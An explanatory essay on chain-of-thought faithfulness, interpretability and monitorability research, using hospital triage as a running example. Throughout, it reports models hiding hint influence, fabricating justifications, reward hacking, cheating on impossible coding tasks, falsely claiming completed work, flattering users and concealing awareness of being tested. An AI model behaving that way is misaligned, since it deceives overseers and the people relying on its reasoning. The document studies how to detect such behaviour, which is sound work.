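Reading 10,000 chains of thought takes people too long, so researchers use software to classify them. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search classified 74.4% as faithful, though this figure is doubtful because the paper's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82%. The same search, with a panel of three language models voting on the texts it had not matched, classified 82.6% as faithful. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% as faithful.

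| Hint | Keyword search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Data tags containing an answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The choice of judge can also change how models rank. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the keyword search and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%.

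For the professor hints, the two judges agreed in 56.5% of cases, which is hardly better than chance. If one judge accepts 97.3% of texts at random and the other 53.9%, they will agree about 53.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, subtracts this:

(0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

Perfect agreement would give 1.

The judges disagreed because they applied different standards. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The keyword search accepts this text because it mentions the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 rejects it because it presents the professor's opinion as incidental. The model chose B only after seeing the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. The text is complete because it mentions the hint, but it is not faithful about the hint's role in the answer.

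No human labelled any of the cases, so there is no independent way to tell which judge did better. Young recommends reporting a range from several judges instead of one number. Comparisons between papers need the same caution, because DeepSeek-R1's score is 39%, 74.8% or 94.8%, depending on the study and the judge.

### A replication on thirty models

A 2026 replication ran Chen and colleagues' test on ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six open-weight models. Anthropic had reported that its newer models followed hints so rarely that the test no longer worked on them. The replication found that all thirty models still followed hints. The newer Claude models did so less often than the models Chen and colleagues had tested, but far more often than Anthropic had indicated.

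All thirty models were more faithful when they followed a wrong hint than when they followed a right one, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference comes from the test's design. A right hint can change the answer only on questions the model first got wrong, and a model sometimes corrects such an answer on a second attempt without using the hint.

The chance correction misses this because it assumes that chance switches fall evenly across the options. Suppose a model switches to a correct hinted answer 60% of the time, would have found that answer unaided 15% of the time, and switches to one of the other two options 4% of the time. The formula counts 2 of the 60 points as chance, when the true figure is 15. If 30% of the texts mention the hint, the formula gives a score of 31% instead of the correct 40%.

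To deal with this problem, the replication dropped every question that a model answered correctly without the hint in any of several attempts. The median difference shrank to 19 points, but all thirty models still showed a difference. For most models, the figures for correct hints come from only a few dozen questions per dataset, so the size of each difference is less certain than its direction.

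A likely explanation is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has to address the conflict in its text. When the hint is right, the model can support the answer with a sound argument and doesn't have to mention the hint. According to Young, Cornish and Rogers found a similar pattern in 2025. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

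Young and Mehta used only wrong hints, so their figures may overstate faithfulness in decisions where both options are defensible. If a psychiatric label tips a model towards discharging a patient whom a reasonable doctor might also discharge, the chain of thought can give that doctor's reasons without mentioning the label.

The replication did not reproduce the results for DeepSeek-R1. The model followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and nobody has identified why. Its chains of thought also seemed much more faithful, which may be partly due to the choice of judge model. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, gave the same chains of thought lower faithfulness scores than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 did, and its scores were close to the published ones.

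One of the chains of thought on which Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude 3 Opus disagreed was DeepSeek-R1's response to a question about an 87-year-old woman who refused insulin and understood that she would die without it. The question contained a hint, a piece of grading code that gave the correct answer as asking a court to appoint a guardian. In its chain of thought, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly concluded that the hospital should respect her refusal. It also mentioned the code several times and at one point warned against relying on it, but it chose the code's answer. In its final answer, it defended appointing a guardian as a way to protect the patient and did not mention the code. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the chain of thought depended on the hint, and Claude 3 Opus judged that it argued against the hint.

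An automated research system carried out the replication's experiments, which people had designed. The write-up puts about 85% confidence in the basic conclusions.

### Summaries in place of reasoning

The newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models in the replication show users only a summary of their chain of thought. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned the hints in their summaries, whereas GPT-5 had been fairly faithful. The newer models may leave the hints out of their reasoning, or the hints may be lost when the reasoning is summarized, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which.

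This weakens the argument that large models can supply visible reasoning, at least for customers. A hospital that uses one of these models through its public interface receives an account of the reasoning but cannot compare it with the original. A lender with a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model is in much the same position. Wijk and colleagues could read the unedited chains of thought after the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access. A hospital that wanted the same access would need to negotiate for it or use a model with open weights.

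### Deleting a step

Lanham and colleagues cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the chain of thought varied substantially from task to task.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a test of this kind to 16 models. They asked a model to answer step by step and split its response into sentences. They then deleted one sentence, showed the model the question again with the remaining sentences, and asked for an answer. "Necessity" is the share of deletions that change the answer. They also showed the model each sentence alone with the question, and "sufficiency" is the share of sentences that lead to the original answer without the others. Their overall score is:

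necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

On 486 medical exam questions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about six sentences per question. Deleting a sentence changed the answer in only about 50 of roughly 2,800 cases, a necessity of 1.7%. Its sufficiency was 88.9%, so its overall score was 0.017 × (1 − 0.889) = 0.002. In one question, about a man who had become ill two weeks after a heart procedure, the model's reasons included a raised count of one type of white blood cell. Deleting a sentence like that almost never changed the diagnosis. OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 74% to 88% on five of the six kinds of task, but only 24% on the medical questions.

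Basu and Chakraborty's test shows that Claude Opus 4.6 did not need any particular sentence of its reasoning, and they call most of the reasoning they tested decorative. The model sees the question again each time, however, and a model that knows enough medicine can answer from the question alone. The test therefore does not show that the sentences misdescribe how the model first reached its answer. A model can also benefit from writing out its reasoning without depending on any one sentence. Doing so raised the accuracy of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 on mathematics by 94 percentage points, yet deleting a single sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time.

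Redundant reasons cause the same difficulty here as with the patient who had low oxygen and confusion, either of which would be enough for admission. If two sentences each suffice for the answer, deleting either one changes nothing, and necessity is zero. Basu and Chakraborty are therefore wrong to reply that a necessity of 0.1%, which GPT-5.4 had when judging whether film reviews were positive, would require at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning.

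A high necessity score can also mislead. Nemotron-Ultra, an NVIDIA model, had a necessity of 73.2% on the medical questions but got only 26.2% of them right. A model that is close to guessing will often change its answer after any disturbance, whether or not it was following its own reasoning. Software errors can also inflate the score. Claude Opus's necessity at sorting news stories by topic fell from 73% to 3.5% after Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program that extracted its answers.

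They attribute the differences between models to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which they say makes a model's answer depend on its reasoning text. The two groups of models they cite, o4-mini and versions of DeepSeek-R1, fit this explanation. But Grok-4's developer has not disclosed how it trained the model, and they classed its reasoning mode as lacking such training based on how it behaved in the test. Grok-4 therefore cannot count as evidence for the explanation.

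Given the medical result, a doctor who signs off on the model's advice can't conclude that the recommendation is wrong just because one of the model's six reasons is false. Telling the model about the mistake will probably not change its answer, so she still has to judge the case herself.

### Reading the answer early

Boppana and colleagues found that a probe or a forced answer can reveal a model's choice long before the text does, especially on easy questions. Probes that used the activations for a single token did little better than chance. Successful probes combined activations from the whole text so far, weighting some tokens more than others. These probes, trained on the easy questions, also worked on the hard ones without further training.

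Boppana and colleagues also examined the places where a model backtracks or expresses a sudden realisation. These turning points occurred almost only in responses where the probe showed large shifts in the model's confidence, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty rather than just a learned style. The evidence was inconsistent on whether the shifts happened at the same moment as the turning points.

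A probe may be able to read an answer from a model's activations while further reasoning could still change it. Similarly, a doctor may suspect pneumonia from a patient's first sentence, but the examination that follows is still a real check, even if it confirms the first guess. The probe might also compute the answer from facts in the activations that the model has not yet combined. Forcing the model to answer early reduces this second problem, because the model itself produces the answer. But a forced answer shows only what the model would answer if it stopped at that point, not whether the rest of its reasoning could have changed the answer.

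The test also does not show why the model favours an answer. If a psychiatric label had led a model to choose "send home" before it wrote anything, a probe could detect the early choice but not the label's influence on it. And training a probe requires access to the model's activations, which companies do not give to customers of their closed models.

### Contradictions without a hint

Real questions rarely contain planted hints, such as a note from a Stanford professor, so Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked in 2025 for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. In separate conversations, they asked models whether X was larger or later than Y, and whether Y was larger or later than X. A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself. If it does so repeatedly and supports each answer with a sensible argument, at least some of the arguments can't be the real reason. The model may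 have been inclined to say yes and chosen facts to support that answer. Small models of the time showed this pattern on roughly a tenth of the question pairs, and the best reasoning models on well under 1%.

This test needs neither a planted hint nor access to the model's internals, and an organisation could adapt it to its own decisions. A hospital could ask a model whether patient A is more urgent than patient B, and later whether B is more urgent than A. But the test detects only influences that make the model contradict itself. A model that underrates the urgency of every psychiatric patient would pass, because it would do so in both versions of the question.

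### No independent record of the true cause

Researchers have no independent record of what produced a model's answer, so they can't check a chain of thought the way they check a medical test against something more reliable, such as an autopsy. Every test of faithfulness therefore measures a substitute. The hint test measures a judge's opinion on whether the text acknowledges one planted factor, the deletion test measures the model's response to an edited text, and the early-reading test measures a probe's prediction.

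The substitutes can give very different impressions of the same model. All three tests have included GPT-OSS-120B.

| Test | Result for GPT-OSS-120B | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint (Young) | Acknowledged the hint in 84.9% of cases, second of 12 models | The text reveals most planted influences |
| Deleted sentence (Basu and Chakraborty) | The answer changed after 0.3% of deletions on film reviews and 10.9% on mathematics | Single sentences rarely matter |
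| Early reading (Boppana and colleagues) | A clear gap between probe and reader on easy questions, and about half as large a gap on hard ones | Some of the text comes after the answer is available |

These results are compatible, because a model can reveal a hint, settle on the hinted answer at once and then write several sentences it doesn't need. But someone who had seen only the first result would trust the model's chain of thought much more than someone who had seen only the second.

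In another experiment, Chen and colleagues made the cause of a model's answers easier to identify by rewarding the model during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, so the hint almost certainly determined its answers. In most of the test settings, the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought less than 2% of the time, and it often made up an argument for the wrong answer instead. This is strong evidence that a chain of thought can hide the main cause of a decision almost completely. It is weaker evidence about models in ordinary use, because few developers would deliberately reward wrong answers, though a faulty scoring program could do so by accident.

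A hospital could run a smaller version of this test by adding a psychiatric history to a few hundred old records, rerunning the model and counting how often the decision changes without the written reasoning mentioning the history. This would give a direct measure for that factor, but as with asthma and the neural networks, the hospital would learn nothing about factors that nobody thought to add.

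## Explaining a large model from its internals

Changing a model's input reveals only the influences that somebody thinks to test, and asking the model for its reasons produces more text to check. An independent check on the model's stated reasoning therefore has to come from its internals, meaning its weights and activations.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break a model's computation into parts that people can understand and work out how the parts interact. They look for patterns in the activations that represent concepts and trace how these patterns affect one another. They then change some of the patterns to check that those patterns cause the answer.

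### Finding concepts in the activations

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. The open model Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096 per token. A concept often corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern with one number for each activation. Researchers measure how strongly the concept is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the pattern and adding the results. With only two activations, (2, 1), and a pattern of (0.6, 0.8), the result would be 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

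Researchers who know which concept they want can find its direction by subtraction. For asthma, they would run the model on many patient notes and calculate:

direction = average activations (notes with asthma) − average activations (notes without)

This has the same limitation as planting a hint, because somebody has to think of asthma first. It is hard to find concepts that nobody listed by reading the model's neurons, the small units that do much of the computation within a layer, because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responds to both the fronts of cars and the faces of cats. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to use the same neurons for several concepts.

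In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the concepts mixed together in the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They trained a substitute for the neurons, made up of 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. They worked out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it. Because the features are learned in training rather than chosen from a list in advance, they could in principle include a dangerous rule that nobody suspected.

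The substitute does not match the original exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention, the part of a model that moves information between tokens, without explaining it.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues next draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly each feature raises or lowers the others on one prompt. They remove the weak links and group similar features by hand.

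The model answered "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have memorised the sentence or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers changed activations in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Without such a test, finding "Texas" in the activations would prove little, because a model can represent a fact without using it.

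### How the model added 36 and 59

On the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed two routes running side by side.

- **A rough route.** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92.
- **An exact route for the last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The model answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it got this answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before.

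Lindsey and colleagues trace the mismatch to training. The model learned to add because training adjusted its weights until its answers were right. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, which describe carrying the one, and nothing in training made its explanation match the method it uses.

The example shows that a model's account of its own method can be fluent and arithmetically correct but still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. It does not show an unfaithful chain of thought, because the model gave its explanation after the answer. If it had written out the carrying first, it might have used those steps.

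The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also turned up in texts that contain no sum. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the model had to supply the year of volume 36, which it could get by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which shows that the feature causes the last digit here too.

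### About a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They decided for themselves what counted as satisfying, and they warn that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One of the successes involved a prompt about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain under her right ribs, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom to check, the model suggested visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active, and the pregnancy and high blood pressure contributed most to activating them. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features,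 the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits a bile duct diagnosis.

A doctor could check an account like that against the patient. It would also be better evidence than a chain of thought, because the intervention confirmed the cause. But the symptoms were textbook ones. In another case, a man was short of breath and had swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. That is a good question for distinguishing two heart conditions, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had chosen it for that reason.

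If the method worked no better on triage than on these prompts, a hospital would have no satisfying explanation for about three in four triage decisions. The hospital also could not limit its patients to those whose cases the method can explain.

### Comparing the text with the computation

Lindsey and colleagues also used graphs to check written reasoning. They gave the model a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it could not easily work out, and added that a person had solved the problem by hand and got 4. The model wrote down 0.8 for the cosine and multiplied it by 5. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the person's answer by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning reached those instead. On an easier problem with the square root of 64, the model found 8 whatever answer they suggested.

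The graph showed that the model had reasoned backwards, although the text presented the reasoning as running forwards. However, the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find. The graph also could not show why the model attended to the person's answer, because the method copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them.

More recent methods try to make such checks automatic. In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, presented VERITAS, which uses a "Jacobian lens" to translate the activations at any layer into words:

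word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

h is the list of activations, and J estimates the average effect, over many texts, of a small change in h on the model's last layer. W holds the weights that normally turn the last layer into a choice of words. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities.

Wang and colleagues took pairs of chains of thought on the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and averaged the differences in their activations. They found the words whose directions were closest to that average difference. Words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" were associated with faithful reasoning. For a new chain of thought, VERITAS measures how strongly the activations match these words at each layer and in each fifth of the text, and how the match changes along the way. A logistic regression then uses these measurements to classify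 the chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful.

The results use balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts, so guessing scores 0.5. VERITAS averaged about 0.74 over five datasets. The best rival method scored about 0.65, and language models that judged from the text alone scored about 0.54. On biomedical questions, VERITAS scored lower, at 0.62 to 0.64.

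Suppose a hospital's AI produces 1,000 chains of thought, 200 of them unfaithful, and a detector correctly classifies 74% of each kind. It will flag 148 unfaithful chains and 208 faithful ones, so most of its warnings will be false.

A more basic limitation of VERITAS is that it often reads the activations of a model that didn't write the text. Wang and colleagues fed finished texts into two small open models and read the activations there, but many of the texts came from other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In those cases, the detector measures how a small model processes another model's reasoning, not how the model that wrote the text reached its answer. It may well detect signs that a judge misses, but Wang and colleagues recommend treating its output as a diagnostic aid, not as the true explanation.

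*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Anthropic for explaining a model's own activations in words. One copy of the model is trained to describe a set of activations, and another to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the higher the reward. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used the method and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down. The descriptions can also reveal what a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. A lender might want to know about such inferences.

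Durán and Jongsma's objection to heat maps applies here too, since one opaque model is explaining another. Training rewards descriptions from which the activations can be rebuilt, so a description in a private code could earn as much reward as a true one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they confirmed their audit findings by independent methods. A hospital would also need independent confirmation before relying on a description.

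### Monitors that read activations

For many safety tasks, a warning is more useful than an explanation. A probe can provide one with little extra computation, because it reads activations that the model has already computed. The simplest probes multiply each activation by a learned weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability that, for example, the model is cheating.

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour and that probes can detect it in real time.

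For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but its priorities shifted substantially over the past year, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations. The reasons include a concern that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down, and a growing number of incidents in which investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

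A monitor can catch bad behaviour without making the model's reasoning visible, and for some decisions it would not catch the problem. If a patient's record mentions a psychiatric history, the model will probably represent that fact whether or not it affects the decision, so a probe for it would flag every such patient. To find out whether the history counted against someone, the hospital would still have to suppress the model's representation of it and see whether the decision changed.

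### How much to expect

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for optimism. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan very likely to find a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to lie. He bet strongly that researchers would develop one within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But he feared that very powerful AI might arrive first, and considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to know nothing about how such systems work. He also argued that opacity already keeps AI out of high-stakes finance and safety-critical work, because nobody can set firm limits on its errors.

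Amodei reported that Anthropic had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small one might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found about 3% of them at most.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied the next month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He had once believed that studying internals was the realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model could fake its words much more easily than its thoughts. He came to think that this argument held internals to a lower standard than behaviour. Interpretability tools also have errors, and finding no sign of deception does not prove that there is none. Someone who understood 99% of a model with a billion concepts could still miss something in the other ten million.

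One commenter on the essay suggested that if researchers understand 99.9% of a model, they can avoid this problem by running only that part. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small pieces of a model they address. The suggestion would work only if researchers came much closer to fully understanding a model than they have so far.

Nanda wanted to continue work in the field and combine it with other imperfect safeguards, since a check on internals may catch what a check on behaviour misses. He thought that reading chains of thought was an easier place to start. He also thought that huge numbers of AIs doing research might achieve what people could not. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems. According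 to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems like the weather, which nobody forecasts by tracking molecules. They also point to the poor record of interpretability research. A DeepMind team spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and those neurons did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which extract features from activations, were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

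Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for directions in a model's activations that represent broad traits such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them without tracing any circuits. Laboratories have moved towards this approach, as the probes they now favour are closer to it than to attribution graphs. But making a model more honest does not show a doctor why it decided to send a particular patient home.

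In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing the growth of AI's abilities, partly because AI that helps to build AI could advance faster than people's capacity to understand and control it. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed how well developers can look inside a model among the factors that determine whether they lose control of it. Amodei had mainly called for faster progress in interpretability in 2025, and his added call for a slowdown suggests he is less confident that interpretability will advance quickly enough without one.

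### Neurons may be easier to read than people thought

Some of the newest research is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that the field misread its evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from an early image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers can study a model directly instead of through an imperfect substitute.

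*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, reports that neurons in language models are predictable and that short descriptions fit them. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, so Goodfire has a commercial interest in the claim.

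*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but in both cases it added the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

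These results weaken one of Hendrycks and Hiscott's main pieces of evidence, that neurons have no single clear role. They weaken the comparison with the weather less, because someone can understand every neuron and still not be able to follow what billions of connections do together. The practical gains are also modest so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that individual neurons help auditors find hidden behaviour, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

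### Whether an explanation must lose too much

Some critics think that no progress of this kind could be enough. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, argues that an explanation small enough for a person to understand must leave out information about a model with billions of parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar argument.

1. What a large model does depends on weights that fill terabytes.
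2. A person can take in an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
3. If a paragraph captured everything the model does, people could use the paragraph and throw the model away.
4. Nobody can replace a large model with a paragraph.
5. Every explanation that a person can take in therefore leaves out some of what the model does.
6. What it leaves out will include unusual cases, and those are often the dangerous ones.

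Conclusion: no such explanation gives people good grounds to leave a core decision to the model.

The third premise is Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanations, applied to a much larger model. A counting argument supports the fifth. A kilobyte holds 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000 possible explanations of that length. A one-terabyte model holds 8 trillion bits, so there are vastly more possible models than explanations, and most models must share their explanation with others. Many sets of weights behave almost identically, so less information is lost than the count implies, but the loss is still too large for a paragraph to fully explain a language model.

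The argument holds against any attempt to explain the whole model at once. But a doctor or patient usually asks something narrower, such as why the model sent this man home rather than admitting him. Nearly everything in the weights, including the parts that encode French and state capitals, would be the same for either answer, so an explanation of the decision can omit it without losing anything relevant.

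Suppose one could express the model's preference for "send home" over "admit" as a sum of contributions, with a positive total meaning "send home":

normal oxygen (+1) + psychiatric history (+2) + everything else (−1.5) = +1.5

The total is positive because the first two contributions together outweigh all the others. Without the psychiatric history, the total would be −0.5 and the model would have admitted him. This explanation is short even though the model is enormous, and it contains what the man would need to object. Real contributions do not always simply add up, because one fact may matter only when another is present, but an intervention can test facts in combination.

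This reply helps the people who deal with one case at a time. It does less for the specialists who check a model before a hospital uses it, because they need to know how it will treat all patients, and a good explanation of one decision doesn't let them predict later ones. They can ask many narrow questions, such as whether asthma ever counts towards sending someone home, but the sixth premise still applies to the questions they don't think of.

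### Decisions with thousands of small causes

Even for a single case, the reply fails if the decision depends on thousands of small factors that no summary covers. Suppose 5,100 details of a patient's record each contribute +0.01 and 4,900 each contribute −0.01. The total is +2, so the model sends him home. The ten most important details account for only 0.1 of that. A list would have to include more than 5,000 details to settle the decision whatever the rest contributed.

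Hendrycks and Hiscott think that many decisions are like this. They compare them to a driver's choice of one parking space over another, which the driver can't explain because many small influences played a part. They also quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

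However, the reply fails only if the many causes have nothing in common that a person could name. If most of the 5,100 details are signs that the patient is young and fit, "he is young and fit" is a short and accurate explanation.

Shone and Dunlap provide some evidence on how often that happens. They found that you usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The model's knowledge is therefore spread widely, but people can still summarise it. But recalling a fact is much simpler than weighing a patient's symptoms. In their medical examples, Lindsey and colleagues found many rules of thumb operating in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

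A hospital with access to a model's internals could test the model's explanations one decision at a time. It could suppress the factors named in an explanation and see whether the decision changes. It could also keep those factors fixed, vary the rest of the patient's record and see whether the decision stays the same. If the explanation fails either test, a doctor should decide the case without relying on the explanation.

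## Whether visible reasoning survives as models grow

Nobody can yet explain most of a large model's decisions from its internals, so the case for trusting such models still depends heavily on their chains of thought. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues called readable chains of thought a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The group included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.

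Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor visible reasoning fragile because several changes could remove it. Much heavier reinforcement learning could let the wording drift away from ordinary language. Developers might also train the reasoning text itself, for example to make it shorter or more polite, which would make it a worse guide to how the model reasons. Training the final answers to look good could affect the reasoning text indirectly. New model designs might also reason in activations and leave nothing to read. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

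### A score for monitorability

OpenAI published a set of such measurements in December 2025, which Guan, Wang and colleagues describe in *Monitoring Monitorability*. A monitor reads what a model has written and answers a question about its behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a programming task. The score is:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest runs that it does not flag. A monitor that flags 90% of the cheating runs and leaves 80% of the honest runs unflagged scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Flagging runs by coin toss scores 0.25, and flagging every run scores zero.

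Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because if 1% of runs involve cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate. On this measure, it scores zero. The score doesn't depend on how often a model cheats, so researchers can compare models that cheat at different rates. As with VERITAS, most of a high-scoring monitor's warnings can still be false when cheating is rare.

To calculate the score, researchers have to know the right answer to the monitor's question. Guan and colleagues used three kinds of test:

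- **Changing the input.** They add something to a case, such as the patient's own guess at the diagnosis, and see whether the monitor notices its influence.
- **Limiting the methods.** They use mathematics and physics problems that experts say can be solved in only a few ways, and see whether the monitor finds one of those methods in the text.
- **Checking the outcome.** They set an impossible programming task. If the model's program passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated.

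In the first kind, nobody knows which individual answers the added fact changed. Guan and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest share of answers it must have influenced, using the formula that Bürger and colleagues applied to the thyroid cases. A monitor that flags that share is given a perfect true positive rate, which is generous because the true share can be higher. Suppose a model follows a hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options. It picks the hinted answer in 85% of runs with the hint and 25% without. The formula gives a minimum of 71% of the hinted answers, but the model had followed the hint in 94% of them.

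Most of the reasoning models scored fairly well, and longer chains of thought generally made them easier to monitor. Monitoring worked less well when misbehaving took little thought. In one set of tasks, the model's tools were broken, and to misbehave, it only had to claim that it had done the work. In another, models judged whether the author of a personal story was in the wrong, and a monitor could rarely tell when a model was siding with the user to please them. Sending a patient home because of a psychiatric label also takes little thought, so these failures are worrying.

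OpenAI also found that asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, made it easier to monitor. Most of the benefit came from the chain of thought the model wrote before replying. A hospital that sees only the replies would therefore miss much of this benefit.

### The monitorability tax

A larger model does more computation per word, so it can keep more of its reasoning in its activations. To measure this, OpenAI trained a series of models over a hundredfold range of computing power, gave them the same kind of reinforcement learning, and ran each with several limits on how long it could reason. It then compared models that were equally good at mathematics, science and programming.

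A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But matching the larger model took more computing power, and using that extra power to let the larger model reason for longer would have given slightly better answers. OpenAI calls this drawback a "monitorability tax".

Suppose a large model triages 85% of patients correctly after writing 200 words, and a small model needs 2,000 words to do as well. For the same price as the small model, the large one could write 600 words and get 87% right. A hospital that chose the small model would have a more readable record and two more errors per 100 patients. Under the strong version of the argument about core decisions, the hospital would have to accept those errors if the large model's reasoning was too hard to follow. Under the weak version, it could weigh them against the mistakes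 staff would catch by reading the record.

The evidence for using a small model that reasons for longer is limited, because OpenAI trained each model only once and its medium-sized model did not fit the trend well. The researchers also did not count the extra waiting time, which matters in an emergency department. Some tasks will be too hard for the small model however long it reasons.

### Better prediction, less writing

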